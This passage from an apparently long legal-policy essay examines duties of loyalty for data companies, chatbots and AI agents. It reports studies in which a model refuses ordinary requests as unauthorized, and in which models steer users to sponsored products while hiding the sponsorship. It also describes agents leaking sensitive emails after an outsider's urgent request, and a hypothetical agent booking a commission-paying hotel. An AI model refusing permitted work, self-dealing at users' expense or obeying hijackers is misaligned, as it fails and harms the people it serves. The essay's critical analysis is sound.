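In such cases, the findings in the model act would put the most vulnerable group first. The company might have to turn the feature off by default or make locations less precise. Richards and Hartzog also draw on work by Andrew Gold, a scholar of fiduciary law, who writes that a fiduciary serving people with competing interests can rank them, treat them fairly and reasonably, or give each impartial regard.

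These methods can produce different answers. The company would choose between them first, and a court might review the choice later. Viljoen wants public institutions that give affected people a say in why and how companies produce data, which a duty of loyalty doesn't provide.

The duty also does little for people outside the relationship, such as those data brokers track. Richards and Hartzog concede this and would rely on ordinary data protection law to bind everyone who handles data. They would also extend the model act's contract rule so that each recipient of data must bind the next to the same terms. Balkin similarly argues that fiduciary duties should "run with the data", and his 2020 essay would extend them to anyone whose data a digital company collects in the course of its business.

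A chain of contracts should work reasonably well for data that starts with a trusted company. It wouldn't cover photos that a company scrapes from the public web, and it wouldn't clearly help the people in the insurance example, because the insurer bought a general pattern rather than anyone's records. Viljoen's argument shows a real limit to loyalty but doesn't justify rejecting it.

### Does it add anything to care or European law?

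Some critics think a duty of loyalty is unnecessary because duties of care and data protection law already provide the same protection. Hartzog and Richards answer that loyalty would not require proof of injury, a requirement they call the harm trap, which defeats many negligence claims over privacy. Citron and Solove (2022) write that "countless privacy violations" go without a remedy because the law fails to recognize harm.

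In *Valuing Privacy Harms while Structuring Data Governance*, a review of Ignacio Cofone's book *The Privacy Fallacy*, Pasquale (2024) notices an inconsistency. Courts reject privacy claims because nobody can show when or where the data will hurt someone. Yet treating "I agree" as a contract assumes that ordinary people can work out those same risks before they click.

A duty of loyalty would change what the plaintiff has to prove. If a period-tracking app secretly sells a user's data to an advertiser, she may never learn what the advertiser did with it. That could defeat a negligence claim. In a loyalty case, she would instead try to show that the company invited her trust and then used her data against her interests for its own gain.

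A duty of loyalty doesn't help with every privacy harm. Pasquale describes how the insurer Aetna sent letters in envelopes with clear windows, revealing that about 12,000 people had been taking HIV drugs. Aetna settled for $17 million, with at least $500 for each person and up to $20,000 for those who suffered additional financial or emotional distress. This looks like carelessness rather than self-dealing, so a duty of care fits it better. The case illustrates why Richards and Hartzog want both duties.

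There are also other ways out of the harm trap. Cofone would let people sue over violations of privacy statutes without proving material harm. The federal rule requiring a concrete injury does not bind state courts, so a state could allow such suits without imposing a duty of loyalty. The duty is still useful because many privacy statutes don't treat exploiting someone's trust as a wrong.

The claim that a duty of loyalty is redundant is stronger in Europe. The GDPR requires companies to have a lawful basis for using personal data and to process it fairly. Richards and Hartzog objected that dark patterns may not involve personal data, but the EU's Digital Services Act now bans manipulative design on online platforms. A duty of loyalty would still cover other services and would make it harder for companies to justify relying on "legitimate interests" as their lawful basis. It would add much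 more in the United States, which has no comprehensive national privacy law.

### Vagueness

Hartzog and Richards report that critics most often complain that the duty is too vague. A designer deciding whether videos should play automatically needs an answer before the product launches, and "act in users' best interests" may not provide one. Some critics expect the opposite problem, that compliance departments will turn loyalty into a checklist and companies will carry on with the same practices.

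Richards and Hartzog compare loyalty to negligence, which is also vague but which courts have made clearer over time. The Fourth Amendment's ban on "unreasonable" searches, now more than two centuries old, applies to heat sensors. Pasquale similarly agrees with Cofone that standards in privacy law become more specific through repeated application. Richards and Hartzog also think some uncertainty is useful, because companies that don't know exactly what is forbidden will avoid borderline conduct. The subsidiary duties they propose would settle many common cases, including autoplay.

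This is a good answer if there are enough cases. Negligence became clearer because people brought many lawsuits. The model act might also produce many, since it lets individuals sue, but a law like Utah's, which only state officials can enforce, might produce very few.

Delaware's experience is less reassuring than Serwin and colleagues suggest. Its courts are strict when directors deal with the company for their own benefit, and Richards and Hartzog want to borrow that test. But the data breach cases concerned directors' oversight, which courts judge much more leniently, and the shareholders lost. If a legislature copied the word "loyalty" without specifying how strictly courts should apply it, courts could apply the more lenient test.

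Vagueness is therefore a good reason to write detailed rules and allow private lawsuits, but it doesn't defeat the proposal. The objection is more serious where a loyalty law affects speech, because courts expect such laws to be especially precise.

### The First Amendment

Balkin hoped that treating companies as fiduciaries would help privacy rules survive free speech challenges. Pozen called this "a First Amendment fantasy." In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to treat professional speech as a separate category with less protection. Pozen added that the cases most helpful to Balkin emphasize a close personal relationship, which Facebook doesn't have with its billions of users. *NIFLA* made Balkin's argument harder to defend, but Pozen may overstate the damage, since states can still regulate professional conduct in ways that incidentally affect speech.

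*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) created a different problem. It concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how large platforms could moderate posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, but a majority said that a platform engages in protected expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own content standards. The majority left open whether the same is true of feeds that respond only to users' behavior, which are among the designs that most concern Richards and Hartzog.

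Two later rulings leave room for regulation, though neither adopted Balkin's theory or relied on a fiduciary relationship. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring TikTok's Chinese parent company to sell the app or see it banned in the United States. The justices accepted that keeping Americans' data from the Chinese government was an important goal unrelated to the content of speech, though they relied heavily on national security. Later that year, the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court refused to block most of a California law restricting "addictive" feeds for minors.

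Rules about collecting and selling data therefore look easier to defend than rules about feeds. They still carry some risk, because in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law restricting the sale and use of pharmacy records for drug marketing. But that law singled out particular speakers and messages, which a general duty of loyalty would not do.

A rule against feeds that damage public debate would be much harder to defend. A judge applying it might have to decide which posts a platform should have promoted, and platforms have a strong defense against that under *Moody*. Richards and Hartzog could reduce the risk by focusing on features such as autoplay and misleading buttons, which a court can assess without judging anyone's opinions.

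Another approach, which Balkin suggests in a 2020 essay, is to attach conditions to platforms' broad immunity from liability for what their users post. He argues that the government could do this because the First Amendment does not require all of that immunity. Platforms would have to accept fiduciary duties, let other applications connect to their services if those applications accepted the same duties, and allow regulators to inspect their algorithms. Companies would probably challenge these conditions too, because the government generally can't make people give up free speech rights in exchange for a benefit.

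## Can a duty of loyalty govern chatbots and AI agents?

A duty of loyalty fits AI agents better than it fits social networks. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks for a user, such as booking or buying. The user gives a company a task and often a credit card, which is closer to hiring a broker than to scrolling through a feed. The duty works well against companies that make money by steering their users. It helps less when an agent makes an unintentional mistake or when a user asks for something that is bad for them.

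### Richards and Hartzog on AI

Richards and Hartzog's duty covers AI in principle, because it applies to the design of technology as well as to data. In *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, Hartzog (2023) argued to a Senate subcommittee that the duty should apply to AI. He criticized transparency, bias mitigation, ethical principles and individual control as "AI half-measures." He supports all four but worries that lawmakers will adopt them and think they are enough. Knowing that a company uses an AI system doesn't help someone who can't do anything about it. Making a system less biased can even make it more attractive to powerful people who want to abuse it.

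Hartzog asked Congress for duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality, and for bans on the most dangerous systems. He warned that companies turn audits and assessments into box-checking. That warning also applies to his own model act, which relies partly on companies' assessments of their own loyalty.

After the hearing, Senator Josh Hawley asked how to stop companies that develop large language models, the systems behind chatbots, from exploiting users' data. Hartzog, Richards and their colleague Ryan Durrie replied for the Cordell Institute (2023) that the law should require more loyalty when people are more exposed to these models. They recommended starting from the Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act, a bipartisan 2023 bill. The bill would have banned data processing and design that "substantially conflicts" with a person's best interests, but Congress did not pass it.

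*A Duty of Loyalty for Emotion Data* (Hartzog and Richards, 2025) applies the duty to data that purports to show people's emotional, psychological or physical state. The chapter adapts parts of their 2022 essay on legislation, and its mostly familiar theory suits chatbots well. For example, a company that detects that a user is lonely and uses this to keep them talking late into the night has a clear conflict of interest.

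### Stanford's proposal for AI agents

*Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, offers a more detailed plan for agents. It raises concerns about agents like Amazon's Alexa for Shopping, which uses a customer's shopping history to recommend and buy products. Amazon doesn't tell customers how the agent weighs Amazon's products against others, or whether profit margins and advertisers affect the recommendations.

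They would make the developers and deployers of agents fiduciaries. A developer trains the underlying model, and a deployer offers the agent to users. Both would have four obligations:

- disclose commercial relationships, such as referral fees, that could influence the agent's decisions;
- ensure that the agent does not steer users toward the company's own products or partners in ways that materially undermine users' interests;
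- use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else;
- get the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions, or before acting in sensitive areas that a statute lists, such as financial services.

The duty falls on companies because software is not a legal person and has no money to pay a judgment. It would apply only while an agent is using authority that a user has delegated, and only within the delegated task. Genasci Smith and colleagues borrow this limit from the federal pension law ERISA, which treats a firm as a fiduciary only "to the extent" that it performs certain functions. A company could therefore owe a user loyalty while its agent books them a flight, but not while the company sells them headphones. Richards and Hartzog set a looser limit based on exposure, so a company that knows a great deal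 about someone could owe them loyalty without ever acting on their behalf.

The brief doesn't name Richards or Hartzog. It takes its idea of loyalty from the law of agency, which governs people who act for others, and it differs from Richards and Hartzog's model in two important ways.

The brief and the model act differ on consent. The brief would let a company use an agent's data for advertising, train models on it or sell it if the user gave informed consent. Under the model act, consent does not excuse a disloyal practice. The brief's position is odd because it argues elsewhere that disclosing conflicts isn't enough, since people need time, attention and skill to evaluate a disclosure, and a decent alternative if they dislike it. Informed consent requires the same things. Careless consent is also more dangerous with an agent than with an ordinary app, because an agent with access to someone's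 accounts may infer that they are ill or in financial trouble.

The model act would also eventually let individuals sue, but Genasci Smith and colleagues don't think private lawsuits would be enough. Users can't see the options an agent rejected, and each user usually loses little. The model act addresses the small losses by letting plaintiffs recover what the company gained, but it has no good solution for users who don't sue because they haven't noticed the betrayal.

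The brief therefore proposes digital identifiers that would tie each agent's actions to a responsible company, and a requirement to report harmful incidents to the FTC. Reporting should work reasonably well for accidents but less well for self-dealing, because a company that deliberately built an agent to favor its partners is unlikely to report doing so. A regulator would be more likely to detect self-dealing if it could inspect the company's commission agreements and its instructions to the agent.

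### The costlier hotel

The brief gives the example of an AI travel agent that books a more expensive affiliated hotel without telling the user about cheaper, better-reviewed ones. Suppose a user asks for two nights near a conference for under $250 a night. The agent books a $230 room at a hotel that pays the agent's company a 10% commission, and doesn't mention a better hotel next door that charges $180 and pays no commission. The user spends an extra $100, and the company makes $46.

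Under the model act, a court would ask whether the company took a disproportionate share of the benefits relative to the risk its users bore. The company would say that the user got a suitable room within budget and saved an hour of searching. But the user would have had the same benefits at the cheaper hotel. If the court compares the two bookings, steering earned the company $46 and only raised the user's bill. That looks like a breach, and mentioning commissions in the terms of service wouldn't excuse it. If the court instead compares the booking with no booking at all, the company has a much better case. The first comparison seems right, but the act should specify that courts must use it.

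The brief's obligations are easier to apply. The company broke the first obligation by hiding the commission and the second by steering the user into a materially worse deal. If the rooms had differed by only $2, it would probably have broken only the first. The third would apply if the company then used the travel dates for advertising without consent. The fourth probably wouldn't apply, since a hotel room isn't a high-stakes purchase. However, Genasci Smith and colleagues want the law to start with sectors that are already regulated, such as health care and finance, so it might not cover hotel bookings like the one in their example for some time.

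If the agent shows the user both hotels and mentions the commission, and the user picks the expensive one for its pool, both approaches should allow this because the user has made an informed choice.

### When users ask for something harmful

Richards and Hartzog put serving people's best interests ahead of obeying them. This is harder to defend for AI agents, because people use agents to carry out their instructions.

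Suppose a user tells an agent to book a $400 room, and the agent can see from their bank account that they then won't be able to pay the rent. An obedient agent would book the room, but one that serves the user's best interests might warn them first or refuse. The model act mostly avoids this problem because its general duty bans only conflicts of interest. If the company gains nothing from the user choosing an expensive room, it can follow the instruction. If the hotel pays it a commission, the company profits from its user's bad decision, and saying nothing about the rent starts to look disloyal. The brief requires companies to serve the user's best interests within the delegated task, but it's unclear whether the rent is part of booking a hotel.

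Chatbots face the same problem when they give advice. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, considers someone who asks for the best vape. Erickson thinks a loyal chatbot could answer while warning of the risks, as a responsible adviser would, and should refuse only egregious requests. Whether to refuse might depend on how severe and likely the harm is, and whether it affects anyone else. This seems a sensible compromise for adults, though it leaves companies a lot of discretion.

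Erickson bases the duty of loyalty on a chatbot's design, and distinguishes this approach from Balkin's. If a company builds a chatbot to seem like an attentive adviser, it should accept an adviser's responsibilities. The company would have to disclose conflicts of interest, such as funding from payday lenders when a user asks about small-business loans. It also could not prolong conversations at the expense of a user's mental health. This last rule is easier to justify than a general duty to give wise advice because it addresses a real conflict between the company's interests and the user's.

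### Could courts act without a new law?

Genasci Smith and colleagues think a duty of loyalty for AI agents needs a statute or regulation. A legal agency relationship requires the person being served to control the agent's actions, and users don't have that kind of control over developers and deployers.

In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (April 2026), Marks builds on work by Balkin, Jonathan Zittrain and Ian Ayres to argue that courts can already impose fiduciary duties on those who deploy AI systems. Marks argues that information fiduciaries never caught on in law because digital platforms had no defined purpose and users didn't really delegate anything to them. But companies now market AI systems as advisers, therapists and companions. Courts have long recognized new fiduciary relationships based on the facts, and Marks would have them consider how a company markets and designs a system,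 how the system presents itself, and how users rely on it. The deployer would owe the duties and could not disclaim them in standard terms of service.

These positions are more compatible than they look. The brief's objection concerns agency law, but some fiduciaries, such as trustees, don't take orders from the people they serve. So a court could reject the agency argument and still accept Marks's. The court would be easiest to persuade in a case about a chatbot sold as a therapist, and much harder to persuade in one about a general assistant that happens to give medical advice.

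Still, relying on courts would be slow, and somebody has to bring each case, which the hotel guest who never learns about the cheaper room won't do. Companies would also resist. Greenwood (2026), in *Loyal Agent Evals*, reviewed the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found that none accepted duties of loyalty. The terms generally make users bear the risk of relying on the product.

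### Can anyone test an agent for loyalty?

Greenwood would avoid the legal dispute by using contracts. A company that sells an agent would commit to specific duties, such as disclosing commissions, and anyone could test whether the agent met them. Greenwood's report, which Stanford's Loyal Agents Initiative commissioned, does not cite Richards and Hartzog.

Greenwood tested the method on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. The model received a sample contract and limits on what it could buy and from whom, then responded to 40 consumer scenarios and 7 business ones. Seven automated checks tested for particular behaviors, such as asking for confirmation before a purchase, and a larger model judged whether each response matched what a loyal agent should do.

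The judge passed 33 of the 40 consumer responses and all 7 business ones. The other seven consumer responses failed because the model refused requests it should have carried out. When asked what a 2018 Honda Civic was worth, it replied that market valuations were outside its authorization. It also wouldn't recommend a restaurant. Greenwood concludes that a model given many cautious instructions can refuse too many requests to be useful.

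The scores are much weaker evidence about conflicts of interest, because only 3 of the 47 scenarios tested one. The model passed all three. It also passed the confirmation check every time, but the check counted refusals as passes because there was no purchase to confirm. The model only wrote text, with no real shop, payment or commission involved, and it is far weaker than the agents companies were selling by late 2026. Greenwood has shown that parts of loyalty can be turned into tests, but not whether commercial agents would pass them.

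Evidence about models used to sell products is less encouraging. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, describes a 2026 test of 23 language models by Wu and colleagues. Most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and hid the sponsorship. They also promoted payday loans when the operator instructed them to.

Cheong and colleagues cite Richards and Hartzog and consider this kind of steering a straightforward breach of loyalty. But they doubt that AI agents can fulfill a human agent's duties, because several companies shape each AI agent's behavior and outsiders can hijack the agent. In one study they cite, agents disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal information after someone other than the owner said the request was urgent.

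The leaked emails are a serious problem, but a duty of care fits them better, since the company gained nothing from the leak. A duty of loyalty fits the sponsored products, because the company earns commissions on them. It can refuse those commissions or keep them out of the agent's instructions, even if the software is incapable of loyalty in any deeper sense. That is a good reason to put the duty on companies, as the Stanford brief does. Doing so also helps when several companies are involved, because a court can start with whichever one took the commission.

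### The bills in Congress

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia wants to put duties like these into federal law. He published a discussion draft in June 2026 and introduced the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) as S. 5051 on July 21. The bill was still pending in the Senate Commerce Committee when the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) analyzed it later that month.

The bill would make large online platforms open their services to AI agents that users have authorized. Companies offering those agents would have to register with the FTC and meet certain duties. Under the June U.S. Senate draft, an agent may not benefit itself to the user's detriment, cause reasonably foreseeable harm, or go against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. It also may not use the user's data for advertising, profiling or sale. No contract or consent can waive these duties, which makes the draft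 closer to Richards and Hartzog's proposal than to the Stanford brief.

The Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) describes this as "a duty of loyalty to their user." The draft's wording doesn't follow the model act, though, and it has some problems:

- It defines the agent as software, then forbids the agent to benefit at the user's expense. In the hotel example, the company gets the commission. A court could still rule against the company because no user would reasonably expect to be steered this way, but the ban on self-dealing should name the company directly.
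- It requires records of what the agent did and lets users ask for them. A record of the $230 booking wouldn't necessarily show the $180 room that the agent passed over.
- It forbids both harming users and disobeying them. When an instruction is harmful, the safest course may be to do nothing, which would encourage the timidity that Greenwood found. The draft also requires ordinary care and diligence, but it's unclear how far that would push an agent to act.

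Mistakes are another gap. Davis Wright Tremaine imagines a user who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive room than they expected. If nobody paid for the recommendation, this may be a simple misunderstanding. Neither the legislation nor a duty of loyalty would settle whether the user, the hotel, the platform or the agent's provider should bear the loss.

The best-known model bill for chatbots, *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), treats chatbots as products and would make companies liable when their chatbots injure people, as they would be for a faulty airbag. It includes privacy, disclosure and safety rules, but no general duty of loyalty. EPIC, a privacy group that helped write the bill, says more than 70 organizations have endorsed it. Fairplay, a children's advocacy group that also helped write it, reports that legislators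 introduced versions in seven states in 2026 and that a federal version, H.R. 9619, is in the House.

Many of its specific rules would still prevent disloyalty. Companies could not sell chat logs or profile users' emotions beyond what a request requires. For users under 18, they would have to turn off features that create an unreasonable risk of emotional dependence or compulsive use.

The bill might even cover the hotel example. It bans companies from using a chat to decide which product to advertise, and it defines advertisements broadly enough to include paid recommendations. If a user asks a chatbot for a room and it recommends a hotel that pays the company, the company may have broken this rule, and nobody would need to work out what the user's best interests were. But the rule only covers paid promotion. If the company owned the hotel and told its chatbot to favor that hotel, there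 might be no payment and so no advertisement, while a general duty of loyalty would still apply.
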